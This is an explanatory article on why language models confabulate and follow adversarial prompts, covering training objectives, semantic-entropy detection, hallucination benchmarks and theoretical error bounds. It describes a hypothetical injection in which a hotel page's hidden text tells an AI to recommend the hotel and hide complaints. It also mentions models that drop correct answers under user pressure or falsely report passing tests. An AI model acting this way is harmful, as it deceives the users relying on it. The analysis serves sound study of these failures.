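# Confabulation and adversarial prompts in language models trained on text

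## How language models learn from text, and two ways they fail

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It can write a letter, answer a question or produce working code by adding one piece after another. Developers build the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models.

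Two failures have persisted through successive generations of language models. One is confabulation, in which a model states something specific and plausible as fact without having the information to support it. The other is following an adversarial prompt, which is input written to make the model act against the intentions of its developer or user. A common explanation, that both failures arise because the model learned by predicting the next word, conflates several different things. Separating them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

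### Tokens and the next-token objective

Language models predict text in tokens, which are chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most developers choose the chunks by how often they occur in text, and the vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average English token at about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Some false answers result from this division into tokens and not from missing knowledge. For a long time, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters.

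The probability of any text breaks down into a chain of next-token probabilities:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The formula is an exact identity of probability theory, so a program that could predict each next token perfectly would also give the correct probability of every complete sentence, article or book. The next-token objective trains the model to give high probability to each token that actually comes next. Developers measure success with the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text.

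Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three words can follow "I really like", and that a half-trained model gives them these probabilities:

| Candidate next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| music | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 0.3 | 1.20 |
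| gravel | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The training text continues with "chocolate", so the loss at this position is 1.20. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "chocolate" more probable after those words, which makes the other two words less probable because the three probabilities must add up to one. If the model had given "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", and "like" 0.5 after "I really", the losses at the three positions would be 2.30, 0.69 and 1.20, with an average of 1.40. Researchers often report the exponential of that average, called the perplexity. Here it is about 4, as if each word had been picked from four equally likely options.

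Averaged over many sentences, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "music" follows those three words 60% of the time, "chocolate" 30% and "gravel" 10%, the probabilities in the table give an average loss of 0.90 at that position. A model that put 0.9 on "music" and 0.05 on each of the others would average 1.26, because its loss would be high whenever one of the others appeared.

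No term in the formula refers to truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one of the same length. Training still rewards knowledge, since a program that has learned geography will predict an atlas better than one that has not. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the varied techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of using what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from those figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better prediction of code is a gain, but it is weak evidence about whether a model will invent somebody's date of birth.

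### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Commercial developers disclose little about it, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family built by the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it web text and scientific papers. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and on up to 100 billion more to prepare it for long documents. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token at each position in the text, then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted, before moving on.

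The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may write an answer or five more questions, as if continuing a quiz.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, it had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example dialogues, usually with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the better one in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a score determines which of them become more likely. Many of these scores now come from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the examples of a unit test, which runs the model's code to see whether it works, and a check that the answer exactly matches the correct one.

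Training the base model for the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. However, the time a stage takes is a poor guide to how much it affects the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's published losses that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in how well they predicted text.

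The training stages also now overlap more than their names suggest. The Olmo 3 developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. A base model from 2025 may therefore have already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which complicates any experiment that compares models before and after post-training to determine which stage caused a failure.

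### How a model produces an answer

When someone uses the finished assistant, the model outputs only a list of probabilities for the next token. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's example, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. A separate procedure, called sampling, picks one. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Models that reason before answering write their reasoning in the same way.

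Always choosing the most probable token produces dull, repetitive prose. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities produces too many odd choices, because unlikely tokens are so numerous that together they come up often. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of "music", "chocolate" and "gravel" go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. Applied to the original probabilities with a total of 0.9, it removes "gravel". Both settings use only the probabilities, so a low temperature makes the model's answers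 more consistent even when the most probable answer is invented.

### One sequence, several sources

A language model receives a chat conversation as one long sequence of tokens. The sequence contains instructions from the company that built the product, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or web pages the system has fetched. Role labels mark the source of each part.

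OpenAI publishes the message format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. A system message controls settings such as how much reasoning the model does. A developer message carries the product's instructions and describes the available tools. In OpenAI's sample conversation, it tells the model to talk like a pirate. A user message usually carries the person's input, an assistant message holds the model's output, and a tool message holds what comes back when the model runs a search or opens a file. If instructions conflict, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. An OpenAI software package converts the labelled messages into a single run of tokens for the model to continue.

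The model learns to follow the ranking during training. The labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the model predicts its next token from the whole sequence. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format, as one would expect if the labels work only because the model trained on them. The same network processes a web page at the bottom of the ranking and the developer's instructions at the top.

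### An invented acronym and a planted command

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports wrong answers from three assistants that were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that the letters most commonly stood for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the assistants said that it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

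Claude's version doesn't fit the acronym, which has no H and ends in a B. All three answers have the form of a correct one, with a confident opening and a string of capitalised words, and Claude's adds a supporting detail about where the fund trades. Sharpton and colleagues observe that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated text with equal confidence, so a user who sees only the answer has little basis for telling which kind it is.

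The other failure is following a prompt injection, an adversarial prompt that reaches the model inside material it was only supposed to read. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare several hotels, and it opens their web pages. One page contains, in type too faint for a human visitor to notice, an instruction telling any AI system that reads it to recommend this hotel and leave out the complaints. The user didn't write the instruction and would object to it, but it is in the same sequence as the user's request, and an assistant that follows it serves the hotel's interests over the user's. The page's text carries the tool label, but its wording may affect the model more than the label does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which text in the style of a user's message still registered inside the model as user text after the researchers had relabelled it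 as tool output.

With the acronym, the model lacked a piece of information and nobody meant to deceive it, whereas the problem with the hotel page came from the page itself, whose author had a motive to deceive. Any account that traces both failures to one origin has to address this difference.

### Four candidate causes

A finished assistant is shaped by its training text, its objective, its way of generating text, and its later rewards. The PGGB answers came from finished assistants, so they cannot show which of these factors was responsible. The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" can refer to almost any of them. Later sections test each factor.

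The simplest explanation for both failures is the content of the training text. The web is full of mistakes, myths and fiction, and a model that fits it closely will reproduce some of them. It is also full of requests followed by compliance. Kalai and colleagues argue that cleaner text would not cure confabulation, because their mathematical analysis finds a pressure towards error even when every sentence in the training data is true.

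That result suggests that the failure comes from the next-token objective, which trains the model to match the distribution of text and has no separate term for whether a statement is true or whether a command comes from someone entitled to give it. If so, base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, should also show the failure.

Training a model to predict the next token is different from having it generate text one token at a time, and either can be done without the other. A researcher can train a model on next-token prediction and then use it only to score finished sentences. Reinforcement learning replaces the next-token objective with a reward, but the model still writes token by token. One concern about writing this way is that the model commits to what it has already written. Once it has written "Polynomial", the rest of the answer has to continue from that word, whereas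 in pretraining the model only continued text that somebody else had written. If this commitment causes errors, letting the model draft, check and revise before it answers should help.

The remaining possible cause is the rewards used in post-training. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help the score, and a developer who selects models by such tests will end up with models that guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), imperfect data and theoretical limits already guarantee some rate of error, and these incentives increase it. Post-training also rewards a model for following instructions, and the sentence on the hotel's page is an instruction. If rewards contribute to either failure, two assistants built on the same base model but trained with different rewards should fail at different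 rates.

More than one of the four may contribute to the same wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces confabulation to pretraining, post-training and generation. This leaves open how much each stage contributes and whether the proportions are the same for adversarial prompts.

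## What confabulation is and how often it happens

A confabulation is a specific, plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that a model gives as fact when it lacks the knowledge. The three expansions of PGGB all qualify. "It may be a technical abbreviation" would be too vague to count, and an invented investment fund in a short story wouldn't count because the story isn't presented as fact. As a workable test, a model has the knowledge if it reliably gives the right answer under any ordinary wording of the question.

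### A medical word and its rivals

In the 1880s the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients, many of them heavy drinkers, who had lost much of their memory and filled the gaps with events that never happened. A man who had been in bed for weeks might say he had gone for a walk the day before. Doctors later called this confabulation, and they still use the word for false memories that a person reports without meaning to deceive. The term suits language models better than "hallucination", which in medicine means perceiving something that isn't there. But the likeness is only in the behaviour, because Korsakoff's patients had damaged memories of their own lives, whereas when a model invents a stranger's birthday, the real date may never have been in its training data.

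The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, adopted the term "confabulation" in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). NIST applies it to false content that a system states with confidence, and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same conversation. This definition is broad enough to cover nearly any confident mistake.

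Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*). They define a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked repeatedly about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as those it learned from false training text, because these have different causes.

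Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. They object that "confabulation" suggests a model usually recalls facts and only occasionally fills a gap, whereas in their view the process is the same whether the output is true or false. The next-token objective lends this view some support because it has no separate term for truth. But the label fits every sentence a model writes, so testers can't use it to count errors or to distinguish a model that abstains when it lacks an answer from one that never does. Current models differ enormously in how often they abstain in such cases.

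### Other ways to be wrong

Plenty of false answers are not confabulations, because the model had the right information, or because the falsehood came from somebody else.

| Failure | Example | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A model invents the year in which a minor bridge opened | The year changes when the tester asks again, or matches no source |
| Lying | A model reports that its code passed a test, after seeing it fail | The true result is in the model's own record of the task |
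| Repeating a myth | A model states that people use only 10% of their brains | The same falsehood is common in the training text |
| Misreading a document | A contract requires 30 days' notice and the model's summary gives 60 | The right answer is in the input |
| Agreeing with the user | A model names the right capital city, then drops it when the user objects | The answer changes with the user's stated opinion |

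Testers can rarely tell from a single answer which failure produced it, so they repeat the question in fresh conversations, supply or withhold a document, or state an opinion first, and check whether the answer changes. An answer can also involve more than one failure. If a user asks when a fictitious war ended, a model that replies with a year both accepts the user's false premise and invents a date. Distinguishing these failures is useful mainly because they have different remedies. For example, a search engine can supply a missing date, but it won't help a model that misreads the page it finds.

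### A lucky guess, a consistent error and an invented source

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, states that it is 14 March, and happens to be right. The statement is unsupported, so it is a confabulation under the definition at the start of this section, but not under those of NIST or Farquhar and colleagues, which require a false answer. A grader with an answer key would mark it correct. This hardly matters for birthdays, because a blind guess is right only about once in 365 attempts. But on a question with two plausible answers, a model that always guesses will be right about half the time, so counting its errors will miss about half of its guesses.

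A model that gives the same wrong year for the bridge every time may be repeating a mistake in its training text that many websites have copied. It may also be confabulating, if no source contains that year and the model falls back on the same plausible default. Farquhar and colleagues would exclude both from their definition of confabulation. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to search the training text, which outsiders can do for few commercial models. Consistency also depends on the settings, because almost any model will repeat itself at a temperature near zero.

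A language model can invent a whole source or attribute an invented finding to a real one. The essay *Just because an LLM said it doesn’t mean it’s true* checks a list of sources on clothing that Claude had supplied. Several did not exist, including a benchmarking report that Claude attributed to the American Apparel & Footwear Association, though other organisations had published reports with similar titles. Claude also cited a real report for a 36% fall in how often people wear a garment before discarding it, but the essay's author could not find that finding in the report. Both are confabulations if the model had no basis for them. Searching for the title easily exposes an invented report, but someone has to read a real report to discover that a finding attributed to it is invented.

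### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned their definition into a detector that needs no answer key. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers: p₁, p₂ and so on. If the model's own probabilities are available, weight the answers by them.
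4. Calculate the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in units called nats.
5. Treat the answer as suspect if H is above a threshold, chosen by trying the method on questions with known answers.

Suppose that four of ten answers about the bridge give 1931, three give 1934 and three give 1928. The shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the three terms of the sum are about 0.37, 0.36 and 0.36, so H is about 1.09 nats. If all ten answers give 1931, there is one group with a share of 1, and H is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If all ten give different years, H is about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The exponential of H is much like the perplexity of a text. For the split answers it is about 3, as if the model were choosing among three equally likely years.

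Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. An entropy calculated on strings of tokens would treat "1931", "It opened in 1931" and "The first traffic crossed in 1931" as three different answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared entropy with and without the grouping over 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored each method on how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which uses the grouping, averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without it.

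The method misses consistent errors because it only measures how far a model's answers agree with one another. If the bridge opened in 1928 and all ten samples give 1931, H is 0, the same as if all ten were right. A myth that is common in the training text will usually go undetected for the same reason. The method also gives false alarms. Ten replies to "Name a river in France" may name ten different real rivers, which gives the maximum entropy even though every answer is correct.

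Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that grouping can also go wrong. Judgements of meaning are noisy, and the usual procedure sorts answers one at a time, so the result can depend on their order. For example, the judging model might accept that answer A matches B and that B matches C, but not that A matches C. If a program compares each new answer with the first member of each group, starting with B puts all three answers together, for an entropy of 0. Starting with A leaves C in a separate group, for an entropy of 0.64. Li and Du instead let each answer belong partly to several groups, and they report steadier estimates, particularly from small numbers of samples.

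### How often models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

Semantic entropy can flag a suspect answer, but measuring how often models confabulate requires questions with known answers and a scoring rule that accounts for abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* for this purpose, arguing that most benchmarks reward guessing. They work for Artificial Analysis, which runs independent tests of AI models. The tested models answer from memory, without a search engine, and another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

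The measure that attracts most attention is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. The figure is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 as 86%. That percentage applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of 43%) and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 6%. The same post gives rates of 94% for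 DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, two other large models from the same period.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in October. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with those it had published, and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, on 42 topics from law to software engineering. Artificial Analysis lists no changes to the formula. Most models score lower on the harder set, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

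Confusion over settings has already affected reports of the new version. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model gives false answers to 4.2% of factual questions. At the model's launch, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 11% at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows 4% for the same model at medium effort, which is probably where the 4.2% comes from. The rate is also a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. Voss places the model among those that answer at least 45% correctly, so its wrong answers can be at most about 2.3% of the total.

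Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, a reader can calculate the rest. The figures marked "about" in this table were calculated this way, and the others are the company's own.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
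|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the leaderboard because it seldom fails to give a correct answer, but when it does fail, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 21 more right than Carbon and about seven more wrong. Carbon therefore becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does roughly three times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it easily might when the question is about a drug dose.

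A low rate may also reflect how few questions a model attempts. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In June 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has only about a billion parameters, too few to hold much of the specialist knowledge the test covers.

### Two hundred microbes that do not exist

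Testers can also detect confabulation by asking about things they have invented, since the only correct answer is that the thing isn't real. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) invented 200 names for bacteria. Fifty were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and fifty were mock Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The rest combined a real genus with an invented species ("Mycobacterium ferrum") or an invented genus with a real species ("Temporibacter coli"). The researchers asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 to classify how much is known about each organism as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name did not belong to a real species. They counted any classification other than "NA" as a "hallucination".

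Models correctly rejected the invented species names in 66% of 11,399 responses. Acceptance rates ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano to 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which is also small. GPT-5 accepted 2.5% of the names. The wording of the prompt also mattered. An older Llama model accepted 98% of the names under a brief prompt and 74% under a long one that spelled out the categories and told it to answer "NA" for species it didn't recognise.

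The task is narrow, because a model that labels "Mycobacterium ferrum" as poorly studied has wrongly accepted that the species exists but has not invented any traits for it. A model can also get a perfect score by being cautious, as it can on the hallucination rate. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 of the models about 3,884 real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others, so they did well on the fake names partly because they tend to reject names, real or fake.

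The researchers also used real species to test how well the models' self-ratings tracked the information available, by comparing each model's ratings with the number of Google results for the species. GPT-4's ratings followed those counts fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.36, and its ratings indicated extensive knowledge of 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

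### Fabricated citations, then and now

Invented references were among the first confabulations to attract public notice. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and searched for every work it cited; 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely fabricate citations, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best current models fabricate no citations or almost none.

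The citation test was part of a larger project. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size by model release date. They counted a finding as "expired" if, on that trend, the effect had fallen to a fifth or less of its original size by September 2026. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The expired findings include miscounted letters, fabricated citations and the habit of abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Confabulation about specialist subjects and invented names of software packages had only weakened.

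These verdicts describe a trend across models, so a failure can be judged expired while some individual models still show it strongly. They are also a reason to treat older figures with care, including those from the microbe test, whose newest models date from 2025. Fabricated references still cause trouble despite this decline. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four scientific repositories. References to non-existent works rose sharply once language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Screening by repositories and journals caught only a fraction of them. Many of the papers' authors will have used models older than those that Queen and Zou found to be nearly free of the fault, and even a rare error adds up over millions of references.

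### Why the rates cannot be compared

The rates given so far, which run from 0.5% to 94%, can't be compared directly because they are shares of different things. For example, if Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and leaves 37 unanswered, its errors are 5% of the questions, 8% of the answers it attempted, and close to 12% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Newspapers could report any of these as the model's "hallucination rate". Walters and Wilder's 55% is a share of references, and a single reply may contain dozens. HalluHard, another recent test, uses conversations of several turns, in which an early mistake can lead to more.

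The choice of questions matters just as much. Artificial Analysis removes questions once most models can answer them, which keeps the test difficult and raises the share of questions on which a model might confabulate. That share would be far lower for the same model on a test of everyday facts, because those facts appear more often in the training text. In the microbe test, every name was fake, so a model could confabulate on all 200.

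Some prompts also make abstention easier than others. When the prompt offered "NA" as an explicit choice, GPT-5 abstained on 97.5% of the invented bacteria. The question about PGGB didn't offer that option, and the same model made up an answer.

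## Why facts that are rare in the training text get invented

Letting a model abstain doesn't always stop it from inventing an answer. In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

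The example opens *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. They added the PGGB answers when they revised it for *Nature* the following year. They argue mathematically that such errors would arise even if the training text were free of errors. The argument depends on several premises, some much safer than others.

### Facts that follow no rule

An earlier version came from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it can't use a rule to work out what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that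 makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

Kalai and Vempala made four assumptions:

1. Each training document states at most one fact.
2. Every statement in the training text is true.
3. Among plausible statements of the relevant kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Once training is over, every statement that the text did not contain is equally likely to be true. They call this regularity.

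The first assumption is mainly a convenience, although Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make confabulation less likely. The second makes the model's task easier, since real training text contains errors that a model can copy. The third is safe for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Regularity is the assumption most open to challenge, because it rules out educated guesses.

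### Why pretraining produces calibration

The argument also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to generated statements. If a model writes each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements should, on average, occur in real text with that probability.

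The test applies to statements because calibration on single tokens means little. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly write gibberish. Calibration is also different from knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

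Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to a group of statements that make up 0.6 of real text. If training multiplies the probability of each statement in the group by about 0.64 and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, the group's total falls to 0.6 and the average loss per statement falls by about 0.02. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss, measured where this multiplier equals one, is the size of the mismatch, here 0.1. A model that can make this kind of adjustment therefore has no mismatch left once its loss has reached a minimum.

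There is some evidence that this happens in practice. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that the base model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. But choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating statements, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration as they define it is impractical to measure for many models.

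### From writing answers to judging them

In the later work, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging one. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the true training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The judge must label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can act as the judge if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their Theorem 1 relates the model's errors as a writer to its errors as a judge:

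error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the calibration mismatch for the group of statements above the threshold. The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

- **False statements that the judge accepts.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If it is above the threshold, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
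- **True statements that the judge rejects.** True statements are half the test, so twice this part of the misclassification rate equals the share of real text below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same share of its own output there. At most |V| true statements can be below the threshold, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so they fill at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest must be false. If the model is imperfectly calibrated, the share can be smaller by δ.

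A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. A model with no information about the date gives each day a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used to judge dates, it rejects all of them, including the right one, and mislabels exactly half the test. The theorem then implies that when the model generates a date, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

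The theorem allows for a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model avoids confabulation by being badly calibrated. If real text always supplies a date, the model's δ is 1, which makes the bound negative.

### The singleton rate

Applying Theorem 1 to a whole body of facts requires knowing how much the training text leaves out. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If one statement is removed at random from a large sample, it will be new to the rest of the sample only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. Statisticians call that chance the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear once the singleton rate, and Kalai and Vempala call such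 facts "monofacts".

The proof then uses a trick. Because the training text reveals nothing about the birthdays of unseen people, it makes no difference if somebody draws the correct dates at random after training has finished. No judge can then be expected to beat a coin toss on those people, so their contribution to the misclassification rate is about half the missing mass. The factor of two in Theorem 1 turns this into the whole of the missing mass. The result is Theorem 3, which covers models that answer questions and may abstain. With a probability of at least 99%:

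error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The last fraction allows for an unlucky sample. In the paper's supplement, Kalai and colleagues first derive it as 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With γ at 0.01, this is (6 ln 300 + 6 ln N)/√N, and they round 6 ln 300, about 34.2, up to 35.

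Take a training set with 100 million birthday statements, 20% of which give a date found nowhere else. With 364 wrong dates for each person, 2/|E| is about 0.5 percentage points. The logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the last fraction is 145.5 divided by 10,000, or about 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The bound is much weaker for smaller samples:

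| Birthday statements | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Minimum error rate at a singleton rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The bound in this example is below zero, and therefore uninformative, with fewer than about 330,000 statements. With fewer than about 8,000, it is uninformative at any singleton rate. A small company that trains a model on a few thousand records therefore can't use the theorem to predict how often the model will confabulate.

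In the theorem's setting, an ideal learner remembers every date it has seen, even once, so its errors all concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. The singletons only indicate how often such people will come up, and the 18% is not the share of one-off birthdays that the model gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner of this kind, which memorises the known dates and picks random ones for everybody else. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in this example is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be raised much. Real models may also forget things they saw only once, which would add errors.

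The percentage also applies only if people ask about each birthday in proportion to how often the training text mentions it. Einstein's birthday appears there often, and models rarely get it wrong. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose writers answer 70% of the birthday questions in the text with a date and 30% with "I don't know." A calibrated model will abstain on about 30% of birthday questions about people absent from the text and invent a date for the rest. It has learned how often writers abstain, which is unrelated to what information the model has.

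### Tests on small models

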